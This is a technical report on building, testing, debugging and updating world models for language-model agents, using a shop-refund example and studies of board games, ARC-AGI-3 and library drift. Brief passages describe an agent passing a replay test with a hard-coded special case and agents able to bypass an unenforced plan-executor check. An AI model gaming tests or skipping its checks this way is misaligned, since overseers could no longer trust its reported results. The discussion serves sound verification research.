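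The acceptance test rejected the program in all ten cases where at least one of the 40 games had ended by the missing rule. In all nine cases where a program without the rule passed, none of the games had ended that way. The remaining program failed for an unrelated reason.

The programs without the rule made their errors at the end of long games, in a few positions that decided who won. Measuring average accuracy on the planner's own positions wouldn't have helped, because these programs were right in at least 98% of those positions. Raising the pass mark wasn't an option, since it was already 100%.

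### The danger formula

Suppose a rule decides a fraction r of random games. One random game misses it with probability 1 − r, and N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. A program without the rule passes in that case, and the planner pays the play cost, the drop in its win rate. If any test game includes the rule, the program fails and the planner never uses it. The expected loss is therefore

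danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

A smaller "rarity" value means a rarer rule. For the chess variant, the play cost is 0.091 and the rarity is 2.5%. With 20 test games, the chance of missing the rule is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, and the danger is 0.091 × 0.60 = 0.055. With 100 games, the chance falls to about 8% and the danger to 0.007. The larger test therefore cuts the expected loss from 5.5 percentage points of win rate to 0.7.

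These figures apply before the test is run. If a program without the rule passes, the planner loses the full 9.1 points, whether the test used 20 games or 100. Testing on more games only makes such a pass less likely. It takes 119 random games to bring the chance of missing the rule below 5%, and about 3,000 if the rule decides one random game in a thousand.

In the formula, the loss in play does not depend on how rarely the rule comes up in random games. That was roughly true here. As Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of competent planners' games that did so stayed between 18% and 28%. If planners also rarely encountered a rule, the loss in play would be small.

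The paper also proves that the play cost is at most the probability that the planner's search queries a wrong part of the program at least once during a game. This is because two planners given the same random numbers, one using the true rules and the other the faulty program, make the same moves until one of them queries a case where the program differs from the rules. If neither does, the games are identical.

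Planners search for actions with good predicted results, so they are more likely than a random choice of actions to hit errors that make an action look better than it is. If the refund program fails to mark an order as refunded, a second refund may look like an easy way to please an unhappy customer.

The paper had to engineer its rule, so it doesn't estimate how often such rules occur in practice. But a shop's records could easily have the same weakness, because most orders are routine, while customers contact an agent about the awkward ones. If 0.5% of recorded refunds involve a payment split between two cards, a test on 100 records has a 61% chance of including none of them. Split payments may be much more common among the requests the agent handles. The formula also leaves out cases where the language model gets examples of a rule but still doesn't write it into the program.

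### Beacon, and errors about what is hidden

When a player can't see the full state, the code world model needs a belief function, which works out the hidden states that fit what the player has observed. A replay test on full states can't check this function, because the records don't show which parts of the state each player could see. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the center square from both players. When the game's description left out that rule, GPT-5.4 wrote a program with perfect transition accuracy, but its predictions of what a player sees were correct only 2% of the time.

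A separate test for the belief function can miss errors for the same reason as before. Beacon is a game designed to show this. Two players, each with a hidden type of 0 or 1, take turns. On each turn, the player has two possible moves, one that is safe and one that loses immediately. Which move is safe depends on the player's type and how many moves that player has made. After eight safe moves each, both players guess the other's type. If only one player guesses correctly, that player wins. Otherwise, the game is a draw.

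The final guess is easy for a competent player because every safe move reveals the type of the player who made it. Two competent players therefore always reach the last round, guess correctly and draw. Two random players must make 16 safe moves in a row by luck, which happens once in 65,536 games.

Aguilar Martín wrote a belief function that is correct until the last round, when it reports the wrong type. In a test on 2,000 random games, 8,156 checks found no mismatches. The planner using this function then lost all 1,200 games against the true model. The error lowered its score by exactly one half per game, because certain draws became certain losses. The chance that 2,000 random games all miss the last round is 97%, and multiplying this by the lost score gives a danger of 0.485.

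Both the game and the faulty function are hand-built. They prove that a wrong belief function can pass a large test and still be useless, but not that language models often write such functions. There was no comparable problem in poker, the more natural example. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, 80 random games are almost certain to cover all 12 situations where a player might have to act. In larger versions, the situations that random play misses mostly come after long series of raises, which good players avoid.

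### How much error can a passed test hide?

A passed test still limits how common errors can be. Suppose a random game has a probability ε of exposing one. The program then passes N games with a probability of at most e^(−εN). If ε were greater than ln(1/δ)/N, a pass would have a probability below δ. So with confidence 1 − δ,

ε ≤ ln(1/δ) / N

If a program passes all N randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most about 3/N. For example, if the refund program correctly handles 300 randomly chosen orders, the shop can be 95% confident that the program is wrong on no more than 1% of orders like those. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the environment. Aguilar Martín applies the calculation to belief functions, but it also works for transitions.

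Passing tests on random games directly limits a program's error only on random games. In Beacon, passing 2,000 of them limits the error to 0.15%. The true figure is 0.0015%, so the bound is correct, but the program still loses every time because its planner doesn't play randomly. A bound on random play can be converted into one for any way of playing only by multiplying it by the number of possible actions raised to the power of the game's length. For Leduc poker, the multiplier is 3⁸, or 6,561, so a limit of 0.037% after 8,000 games becomes more than 200%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

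The tests must also be new, because a program that the language model has corrected using the same records may fit them without being right elsewhere. A version of the bound covers this case, but it depends on the program's length. For a program of 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, it takes about 7,000 tests before the bound even drops below 100%. Keeping some records back until the program is finished is much more efficient.

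### Testing where the planner will go

The simplest remedy is to include games played by a competent planner. Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random Beacon games with one that a planner played using the true rules. The test then found four mismatches and rejected the faulty function.

One game was enough only because every competent game of Beacon reaches the error. In the chess variant, if a quarter of competent games ended by the missing rule, a 95% chance of catching the omission would take 11 competent games, still far fewer than 119 random ones. The pass mark has to stay at 100%, because in one trial with competent games among the records, a program without the rule scored 99.96%, which many people would accept.

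The other remedy is adversarial search, which actively looks for a counterexample. It follows the unfinished lines of play as deep as it can and compares the program with the true game at each state. In Beacon, it found the error after 17 states. This was easy because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one line to follow. In most games the number of lines grows exponentially, and a search that stops early without finding an error proves little.

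Both remedies need a trusted version of the environment to supply the right answers. A board game has one, and a shop might have a test copy of its database. Without one, the agent could plan with the new program, try the chosen actions where mistakes do little harm, and compare the results with the program's predictions. But this check can miss errors, because the program's predictions determine which actions the planner chooses. If the program wrongly predicts that a refund will fail, the planner never tries that refund and the error goes undetected. Aguilar Martín avoided this problem by using only the true game to generate test positions.

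### What "verified" means in *World-Time Compute*

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, make a more optimistic case. They want to train language models on data from simulated environments, and argue that the data is reliable because the simulators are verified code. A program counts as verified if it meets these conditions:

- It parses and has the required inputs.
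- It runs on a set of sample cases without breaking any property that the designer declared.
- Optionally, a second language model has compared it with the written rules and found no fault.

None of these checks compares the program with real transitions, so a refund program that pays the right amount to the wrong place could still count as verified. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't establish that the rules are right.

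They measured correctness separately, in three small simulated environments with hand-written reference versions: a shared orchard, a triage queue, and a software team whose unfinished work causes bugs. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote one program for each environment, and the programs exactly reproduced all 24 test rollouts of 20 steps. When the same model predicted each state directly, it got none of the 24 rollouts completely right.

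This is good evidence that correct code avoids rollout drift, but weaker evidence that the code will be correct. All 24 rollouts came from three programs, and a deterministic program with the right rules will get all eight of its rollouts right. A method can also produce exact rollouts without the right rules. In the software environment, one that looked up the most similar of 10,000 recorded transitions also completed all eight rollouts, but it was right on only 30% of cases chosen to exercise every branch of the rules. The program was right on all of those cases, which is better evidence that its rules are right than its rollouts are.

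The checks were also poor at rejecting wrong programs. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the code and could repair rejected drafts, all eight attempts ended in an accepted program, but these programs were right on only 65% of the test cases on average. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 100% with four interacting rules to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. Larger models can handle more rules, as the board games in the previous section show, but passing this kind of check would be no stronger evidence that their programs are correct.

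Schwoebel and colleagues also tried a check that needs no reference version. They had language models write the same program several times and looked for disagreements. Across 30 programs and 900 comparisons, departures from the majority identified every error with no false alarms. This check takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it fails when all the programs make the same mistake. A rule missing from the description would cause such a shared mistake, so the check would probably have missed the omission in the chess variant.

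### Valid models of the wrong situation

A language model can also write a different game from the one described, even when the description is complete enough for a person. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mechanical validity from faithfulness. A model is mechanically valid if it runs and is consistent (for instance, its probabilities add up to one), and faithful if it represents the situation in the description.

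The study had five language models formalize each of nine simple games three times. The researchers had written a reference version of every game. They matched up states and actions that differed only in name, then compared the structure of each model's version with the reference over the first three moves. The F1 score combines how much of the reference the model's version reproduced with how much of the model's version the reference supports.

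| Language model | Mechanically valid | Exact match with reference | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 of 27 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 of 27 | 9 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 of 27 | 6 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 of 27 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 27 | 1 | 0.17 |

Of the 135 models, 134 were valid, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The most common problem was extra structure. In a bidding game with two bid levels, Claude Opus 5 wrote a model that allowed four and had 101 states. The extra levels change the strategies open to the players, so a planner using the model would solve a different problem.

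Not all the low scores reflect errors. Two people can divide the same game into states differently, and the comparison penalizes that. The much older Llama 3.3 had the most exact matches, which suggests that the score partly rewards simple models. Scores also varied more between games than between language models, so some descriptions probably allowed several reasonable readings.

Djaffal and colleagues also studied open-ended situations, such as a robot arranging seats for a dinner where the host and the venue want different things. In nine situations with competing interests, four of the five language models tended to leave things out rather than add them. In separate cases that depend on local customs, naming the country changed the structure of the resulting models but hardly changed their results on an automated checklist of what they should contain. On the nine games, all 135 models,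 including the invalid one, passed the same kind of checklist.

A checklist like that is a poor substitute for human review. The researchers designed a procedure in which people read each scenario and mark what a model must, may and must not include, but had not yet carried it out. They also did not measure whether less faithful models led to worse plans.

### Proofs that hold relative to a world model

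A formal proof can remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches to AI safety that rely on formal guarantees and share three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an inspectable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

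The guarantee has to be relative because a proof connects one formal object with another. "The agent never refunds an order twice" is a claim about what happens in the shop, so nobody can prove it without a formal description of the shop. The first refund function in this report refunds an order only if its status is "delivered", every refund changes the status to "refunded", and no action changes it back. Therefore, no sequence of actions in the model refunds an order twice. But if staff can reset an order's status by hand, which the function doesn't represent, the shop can still refund an order twice even though the proof is valid.

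The main objection to the proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is that nobody can prove that the world model accurately describes the world. In response, the paper requires only that the model be detailed enough for the specification in question. The model can be a set of models or a probability distribution over them. Where feasible, it should also be a conservative overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that could really happen and probably some things that couldn't.

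For the shop, an overapproximation might let staff change any order's status at any time. Anything proved for this broader model also holds in the real shop, provided the model covers everything that can happen there. But the proof about double refunds now fails, because the model includes the case where staff reset the order. This failure is useful because it shows that the shop should keep a separate record of payments. The drawback of overapproximation is that a model supports fewer guarantees as it allows more possibilities, and supports none if it allows everything.

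Critics doubt that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and informative. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, dismissed the idea, and there was also a question in the comments about how anyone would do it for human psychology. The customer in the shop illustrates the difficulty. A model in which the customer can type anything is broad enough to be sound, and it may be sufficient to prove that no message triggers a second refund. But it can't help prove that the agent never misleads a customer, because that depends on what the customer comes to believe.

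Martinez Suñe responds to another criticism, that the approach promises a failure rate of zero, by pointing out that the safety specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. But this doesn't answer the objection about the world model. If the model puts the chance of a failed payment at 1% and the real figure is 10%, a proof that harm is rare enough will understate the risk by a similar factor.

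Monitoring a system while it runs still seems useful when the guarantee depends on a world model, although the first commenter also argued that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The proof assumes that the model matches the shop, and monitoring can check this by comparing what happens there with what the model allows. If an order goes from "refunded" back to "delivered", the shop knows that the guarantee no longer holds, possibly before anyone has paid twice.

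## How is an error in a world model traced and repaired?

Suppose the agent promised the customer with the $40 gift-card order a refund to a bank card, but the money arrived as store credit. If the shop's policy and software haven't changed, the planner may have picked a bad plan, the world model may contain a wrong rule, or the agent may have been mistaken about the order.

### Running the failed plan again

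With an explicit or code world model, a developer can rerun the failed plan inside the model from the state the agent believed it was in. If the plan fails there too, the planner is at fault, because it chose a plan that the model predicted would fail. But if every plan fails in the model, the planner had no better option, and the developer should check whether the model wrongly rules something out.

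If the plan succeeds inside the model but fails in the shop, either the model's rules or the agent's reading of the state is wrong. The developer can find out which by running the model again from the true starting state, taken from the shop's database. Suppose the customer paid by gift card, but the agent believed it was a bank card. The refund function predicted $40 to the bank card, and the shop paid $40 in store credit. If the function has a gift-card branch, it predicts store credit when rerun with the correct payment method, so its rules are right and the agent misread the order. Without that branch, it still predicts a refund to the bank card, so its rules are wrong.

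| Plan run from the believed state | Prediction from the true state | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not needed | Planner | Search longer or change the planner |
| Succeeds | Matches the real result | Reading of the state | Look up the payment method before planning |
| Succeeds | Differs from the real result | Rules of the model | Add the gift-card branch |

In a longer plan, the developer should compare the predicted and actual results of every step and start with the first mismatch, since later ones may follow from it. A single mismatch is weaker evidence of a model error when outcomes depend partly on chance. If an order lookup times out 35% of the time, for example, a good plan can still fail. The developer should also check the model's definition of success. A model can predict every state correctly but count any refund as a success, even when the customer wanted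 the money on a card.

The developer can't make the same separation when the knowledge is left in the weights. Putting the correct payment method in the prompt can still reveal a misread order, if the agent then behaves properly. But if the agent still promises a card refund, the developer can't run the plan through the world model alone, because the same weights hold the policy. The developer can ask the agent what the refund tool will do, but the answer is a new prediction and may draw on knowledge the agent didn't use in its original choice.

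### Modelling errors in 160 game traces

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, and later levels build on the same mechanics. In May 2026, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, examined 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the models' written reasoning. Both models scored below 1% on the benchmark. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for every game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

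Most often, a model identified what an action did but didn't infer a rule of the game from it. In one painting game, Opus had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container, and by step 6 that another applied paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container before dipping it to reproduce the target pattern. A shop agent would make the same kind of error if it detected that store credit rose after a refund but never connected this with the gift card.

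The models also interpreted unfamiliar games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted actions testing ideas from Breakout.

Some models completed a level using a wrong rule and kept using it in the next. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported the active character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and the run never recovered from the mistake. The diagnosis described above would have missed this error at first, because it starts only when a plan fails.

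ARC Prize also found that Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but didn't commit to it. This comparison is tentative. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard tests, so the team used a separate setup that asked it for more explicit descriptions. The team also didn't report how many runs had each kind of error.

Some of these errors may have come from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar confusion in a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

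OpenAI has an interest in a more favourable explanation of its model's low score, but the comparison shows that a memory fault can look like a modelling error. A model may fail to apply a rule on the second level because it no longer has the reasoning that led to it. Developers should check what information the agent still had when it acted before they repair anything. Memory probably wasn't the whole problem, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

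### Debugging tools for a code world model

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its theory of each game in a Python program. Its tools automate much of the diagnosis above. The plan executor runs a proposed sequence of actions in the program and the real game at the same time. It compares the predicted screen with the real one after each step, stops at the first difference and saves the evidence. The agent's instructions require it to treat any mismatch as a modelling error and resolve it before continuing.

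*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) gives the agent a fixed four-part structure for its program. One part works out the initial state from the first screen, one applies the transition function, one draws the predicted state as a 64×64 grid, and one plans.

The main checking tool replays every recorded attempt, from the first level to the current one. It reconstructs and draws the initial state, then checks that every cell matches the real screen. Next it applies the recorded actions, checking after each one that the program's whole screen and game status (running, won or lost) match the record. If the initial screen is wrong, the fault is probably in the reading of the state or in the drawing code. If the first mismatch appears after an action, the transition function is the more likely cause, though a hidden fact that the initial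 screen doesn't reveal could produce the same result.

The instructions forbid the program from loading recorded observations, except for the first screen and, in games that show only part of the starting layout, a saved reconstruction of it. Without this rule, the agent could pass the replay test with a program that just returned the recorded screens.

Another tool tests whether the planner can find a sequence of actions that wins each completed level inside the program. If the replay test passes and this one fails, the fault is probably in the planner. The test leaves out the current level until the agent has solved it, because the program's version of that level may be impossible to win.

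When the agent can't explain a visual detail but needs to continue, the tools let it add an override, a small patch that changes only the drawn screen. The checker prints a warning whenever an override is in use, and the instructions call overrides "modeling debt", a sign that some rule, object or hidden variable is missing. In the shop, an override might record that one order ended with $5 more store credit than the program predicted. The agent can keep working, and the unexplained $5 stays on record as a possible clue to a loyalty bonus.

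The agent has to run the tests itself, because the controlling software doesn't enforce them. The first agent could also bypass the plan executor and send actions straight to the game. In the second study, the executor was still among the files, but the instructions no longer mentioned it. Exact matching may also lead the agent to spend effort on details that don't affect play, though Rodionov notes that it can draw attention to a visual clue the agent would otherwise overlook.

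### Special cases and simplification

An agent under pressure to pass a replay test can do so without learning anything general. Suppose order 1043 is the only gift-card refund in the records. This patch removes the mismatch:

```python
if order["id"] == 1043:
    new["store_credit"] += 40
```

The program now reproduces every record but will be wrong about the next gift-card order. A correct repair makes the result depend on the payment method, so it also covers orders the program has never seen. Both repairs pass the replay test, so another criterion is needed to favor the general one.

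Rodionov's agents use simplification to trace and repair errors in their world models. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the rules and of whatever they leave unexplained. The controller regularly asks the agent to assume that the real game is simpler than its program and to look for distinctions that the evidence doesn't require, but the agent doesn't calculate a description length. The agent should replace special cases with shared rules and move facts about a single level out of the main logic. Early in a game, it receives one short prompt of this kind. Later, it receives four in a row, three about the world model and one about the planner.

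Simplification can also damage a program that is only partly right. In the second study, it raised scores in three of four combinations of model and reasoning effort but lowered them in the weakest one. Rodionov suggests that repeated rewriting is harmful when the agent hasn't yet formed a stable theory. In that comparison, the weaker agent also had to devise its program's structure, which gave it more to manage.

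Neither replay nor simplification prevents what Rodionov calls tunnel vision, in which the agent keeps refining a wrong theory and never considers another. In one run, the agent took 1,008 actions on the first level of a game, where the human baseline is 61. Rodionov excluded this run from the results because a machine restart had interrupted the batch. If a later version of the agent loses after many actions on the same level, it gets an extra prompt to look for evidence it has missed, form a new hypothesis and state a different plan. That version did better, but Rodionov had also made the game software faster, so the effect of the prompt is unclear.

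Rodionov proposes two further remedies that he had not yet tested. Several agents could build rival models while only one of them acts in the game. The agent could also choose actions because their results might contradict its current theory. In the shop, the agent could look for an old gift-card refund in the records before concluding that all refunds go to bank cards.

### Examples of a missing rule

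If a program lacks a rule, the obvious repair is to show the language model cases where the rule applied. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* tested this on its chess variant, again leaving out the rule that counts pieces at the move limit but adding different sets of examples. As before, a planner using the resulting program plays against a planner using the true game, so a win rate of 0.50 means the two are evenly matched. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the programs except where noted in the table.

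| Material for the repair | Examples of the missing rule | Accuracy on the test | Rule learned | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games only | 0 | 100% | No | 0.28 |
| Games between competent planners | About 2 | 99.96% | No | 0.28 |
| Three rounds of the program's own games, with correct outcomes added | 3 to 11 | 99.4–99.7% in two rounds, 0% in one | No | 0.28–0.42 |
| Artificial positions | 120 | 91.6% | No | 0.35 |
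| Artificial positions, GPT-5.4 | 120 | 0.4% | No | 0.05 |
| Positions from real play | 54 | 95.9% | No | 0.35 |
| Positions from real play, GPT-5.4 | 54 | 95.9% | No | 0.42 |
| Complete rules and artificial positions | 120 | 100% | Yes | 0.53 |

The examples revealed the fault, since accuracy fell below 100% as soon as the test included them, but they didn't repair it. When the language model had the rule in words, it wrote a correct program at the first attempt, so the difficulty wasn't in coding the rule. GPT-5.4 even broke correct parts of its program while trying to fit the artificial positions, which could never occur in a real game.

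Each row is based on one attempt at writing the program and 30 or 40 games, so the differences between win rates mean little. A measured rate of 0.28 over 40 games is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.16 to 0.43. No program written from the incomplete rules contained the missing rule. This result is more reliable, and it also held in 120 further runs that supplied 40 to 200 games at the start and new games with each correction.

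Aguilar Martín found and reported a serious flaw in those 120 runs. The error messages were cut off after 200 characters and never included the correct values. The first prompt showed only 30 transitions, while the missing rule applies after about 100 moves. The language models had therefore hardly seen the rule, and the attempts in the table may have had the same problem. He corrected the messages to give the expected and actual result of each failed case, and ran 12 more attempts. All 12 programs still lacked the rule. Nine reached about 99.9% accuracy, with errors only in the cases that the rule decides.

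Some language-model agents can infer rules from observation and write them as code. Rodionov's agents receive no rules, but some of those using GPT-5.4 completed whole games with programs they had built from observation. WorldCoder also learned how the teleporters in a modified Sokoban worked. Aguilar Martín's conclusion that language models translate rules into code but don't infer them is therefore too broad as a general description, and he limits it to the models and conditions he tested. In his chess experiment, the language model could only revise its program in response to failures, whereas Rodionov's agents and WorldCoder could choose what to try next. The chess model also had written rules and may have given them more weight than a few odd results, which would be a different weakness from being unable to infer a rule.

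If the shop's program keeps failing on gift-card refunds, adding 50 more of them to the records may help less than adding the missing rule to the description: "Refunds for gift-card purchases go to store credit." The failed cases are still useful, because someone has to notice what they have in common before writing the rule.

### Rules that correct a language model's predictions

When a language model predicts each state itself, there is no program to correct, but one option is to leave the model unchanged and add rules that override its predictions. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou et al., 2025) takes this approach. Its agent acts in the environment, and the system compares the language model's predictions with what happened. A language model then proposes rules from the recorded steps, such as a condition under which an action fails, and turns them into short pieces of code. The system keeps a small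 set of rules that together account for as many of the wrong predictions as possible, which discourages a separate rule for every mistake.

During planning, the language model might predict that a refund to a card will work. If a learned rule says that gift-card orders can't be refunded to a card, the code rejects the prediction and returns the reason to the agent, which then proposes another action. The system also records what tasks require and where things are, so some repairs change this recorded state instead of the rules. Li and colleagues' survey reflects this mixture by listing the system under both structured text and executable code.

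Zhou and colleagues tested the system in ALFWorld and in Mars, a survival game that changes some familiar rules so that common sense can mislead the player. They report higher success rates than for the other language-model agents they compared it with. These rates measure the whole agent, so they don't show how many individual predictions the rules corrected. The method is better suited to errors that make an action fail, because the failure clearly signals a wrong prediction. If a refund succeeds but goes to the wrong place, the system has to notice a difference between two account balances.

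A developer can read, test and delete each rule separately, but a rule learned from a few failures may be too broad. If the first three card refunds to fail were all for gift-card orders over $30, the system might wrongly learn that card refunds fail for any order over $30.

### Editing or retraining the weights

The remaining option is to change the weights. Locate-and-edit methods try to do this one fact at a time. The best-known early method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a fact is stored, they garbled the name of its subject in a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the network's original activations in one place at a time. Places where this brought the answer back probably help to retrieve the fact.

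ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a place as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, stands roughly for the subject, and multiplying it by W gives another list v, the value, with what the model retrieves about that subject. To attach a new value v* to the key k*, ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, so the edit succeeds for that key. The formula uses the matrix C, which summarizes the keys the layer normally receives, to change their values as little as possible. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023), spreads such changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

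Both methods suit facts of the form "this landmark is in that city". A refund rule is harder to express that way because it has conditions. Where the money goes depends on how the customer paid, whether the order has arrived and how long ago, and no single subject represents all of these conditions.

An edit also has to change whatever follows from the new fact. If someone corrects the shop's return window from 30 days to 14, the model should also refuse a return after 20 days. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to make these related changes. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. This matters a lot for agents, which mostly need to act on a rule's consequences rather than recite it.

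*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also casts doubt on the high success rates in earlier papers. Many tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word and checked whether it predicted each next word. Yang, Sun and colleagues instead let the edited models write their own answers, as they would in ordinary use, and success was far lower. Performance collapsed when the researchers made many edits in succession, as a shop would if it edited its agent's model after every complaint. These studies tested factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about agents, but acting on an edited rule is probably harder than answering a question about it.

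Fine-tuning on corrected examples doesn't require anyone to find where the knowledge is stored. The examples can also show a rule's consequences across different payment methods, delivery dates and wordings. The main drawback is that training can change many weights at once, including some that support unrelated abilities, which the model may then lose. Mixing older examples into the training data reduces this forgetting but doesn't rule it out. An agent trained only on gift-card refunds might start offering store credit to customers who paid by credit or debit card. After retraining, the shop would have to retest those refunds and every other task it relies on the agent to do.

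## What happens when the environment changes?

On 1 June, the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14. The customer whose $40 order arrived 20 days ago can no longer return it. A world model that predicted this refund correctly in May is now wrong, although nobody has altered it.

An environment change means that the real transition function has changed since the model was made. In rollout drift, the environment stays the same, but the model's errors build up over a long rollout. To tell the two apart, the agent can read the real state from the database and predict one step from there. Restarting from the real state removes drift, but an outdated model gets even the first step wrong and will keep doing so until its rules change.

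### The new return window in each form

With an implicit world model, the agent promises the refund and calls the tool. If the tool enforces the new window, it returns an error, which may be the first sign that the window has changed. If the shop has changed only its written policy, the tool pays out the $40 with no sign of a mistake. The operator has to put the new window in the prompt or retrain the model.

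An agent with an explicit world model writes down the refund it expects. If the tool rejects the refund, the order's status is still "delivered" and the credit is still $0, so a simple comparison with the prediction shows which fields differ. How easy the error is to fix depends on whether the 30-day figure came from a written rule or from the model's weights.

With a code world model, the planner chooses the refund because the program predicts that it will work. A tool like Rodionov's plan executor will stop when the result doesn't match the prediction, but the program remains as static as a set of weights until someone corrects the number. Its perfect score on May's records doesn't show whether its predictions are correct for June.

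In all three forms, a change that relaxes a rule is harder to detect than one that tightens it. If the shop later goes back to 30 days, an agent that has learned the 14-day rule will turn customers away without calling the tool, so no error will reveal the change.

### How outdated is a language model's knowledge?

Software libraries provide some of the clearest evidence because every release has a version number and researchers can check exactly what it contained. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. They compared functions that stayed the same across all versions with functions that were added, removed or modified.

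GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on the unchanged functions and 86.1 on the others. The largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9. The gap was widest for the latest releases, and Cipollone and colleagues found that closeness to the models' training cutoffs didn't explain it. They attribute the gap to training on text that mixes many versions without separating them. This probably explains part of it, because when models had to recall a function's parameters, typically 6% to 14% of their answers belonged to a different version. But newly added functions also appear less often in the training text, so their rarity may explain some of the gap.

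These models answered without tools or extended reasoning. In a partial repeat with reasoning, scores rose but the gap kept widening at the same rate across releases. An agent with tools could look up the current documentation, but it may have no reason to, because an outdated call often still runs.

### Does documentation in the prompt overcome old knowledge?

LibEvoBench gives only a partial answer. Naming the library version in the prompt didn't help, while adding a description of the missing call raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. But that description gave the call's purpose but not its name, so it mainly indicated which function the programmer wanted and didn't have to correct outdated knowledge of the library.

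Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and gave them to 11 models with earlier training cutoffs. Each model had to write an example using the changed function. In one condition, it got a short description of the change, and in another it also got the full documentation.

With the description alone, 74.6% of the answers made some use of the change, and 42.6% of those ran. With the documentation, 92.9% used it, and 66.4% of those ran. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share that ran to about 74%, so about a quarter of the programs that used the change still failed to run.

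Old knowledge seems to be only one reason for the failures. With documentation, about 58% of the examples ran when a library had modified a function, and about 64% ran when the function was new. The models had no old version of a new function to unlearn, yet more than a third of those examples still failed. On modified functions, GPT-4o mini even did worse with the full documentation, falling from 78% to 70%, though the two rates cover slightly different sets of answers. All 11 models are old by now, and current ones probably follow documentation better.

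Other researchers change the model itself. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) modifies a model's activations to control whether it relies on its old knowledge or on conflicting information in the prompt. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) edits the weights to correct outdated calls.

### Changed tools and redesigned websites

Changes to a tool's interface, such as a renamed parameter, can cause an agent to fail even though it normally reads the tool's description afresh for each task. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed parameters, left outdated examples in the descriptions and added similar tools, without changing what the original tools did. Of 200 tasks from a standard benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 58.0% with the altered interface and failed 45 that it had solved with the original.

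A simple check recovered most of the loss. A program compared each call with the current interface and returned any errors to the model, which then tried again. Accuracy rose to 80.5%, compared with about 61% from rerunning the same prompt. The check worked well because all 45 new failures were visibly malformed or incomplete calls. Tests on a second benchmark suggest that the extra tools caused most of the damage, so these results are better evidence about distraction than about outdated knowledge.

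The change to the return window is harder to catch this way, because the refund call has the same form before and after 1 June. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kraishan injected faults into tools and agents flagged wrong but plausible values far less often than explicit errors. An outdated price or balance is likely to look plausible.

Websites change their layout as well as their rules. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modeled on different eras of the web. The 231 goals and the underlying data were the same in every version, so any difference in success came from the interface. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes. Agents that read the page as text became brittle after fine-tuning on a single version.

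After training on several versions of the environment, a small Qwen model's success rate rose from 20.4% to 37.7%, and a small Llama model's rose from 0.7% to 27.0%. To produce the training examples, people wrote plans that didn't depend on the layout, and a stronger agent carried them out on every version. Part of the gain may come from the training method, which also taught the models to write out their reasoning, plans and notes.

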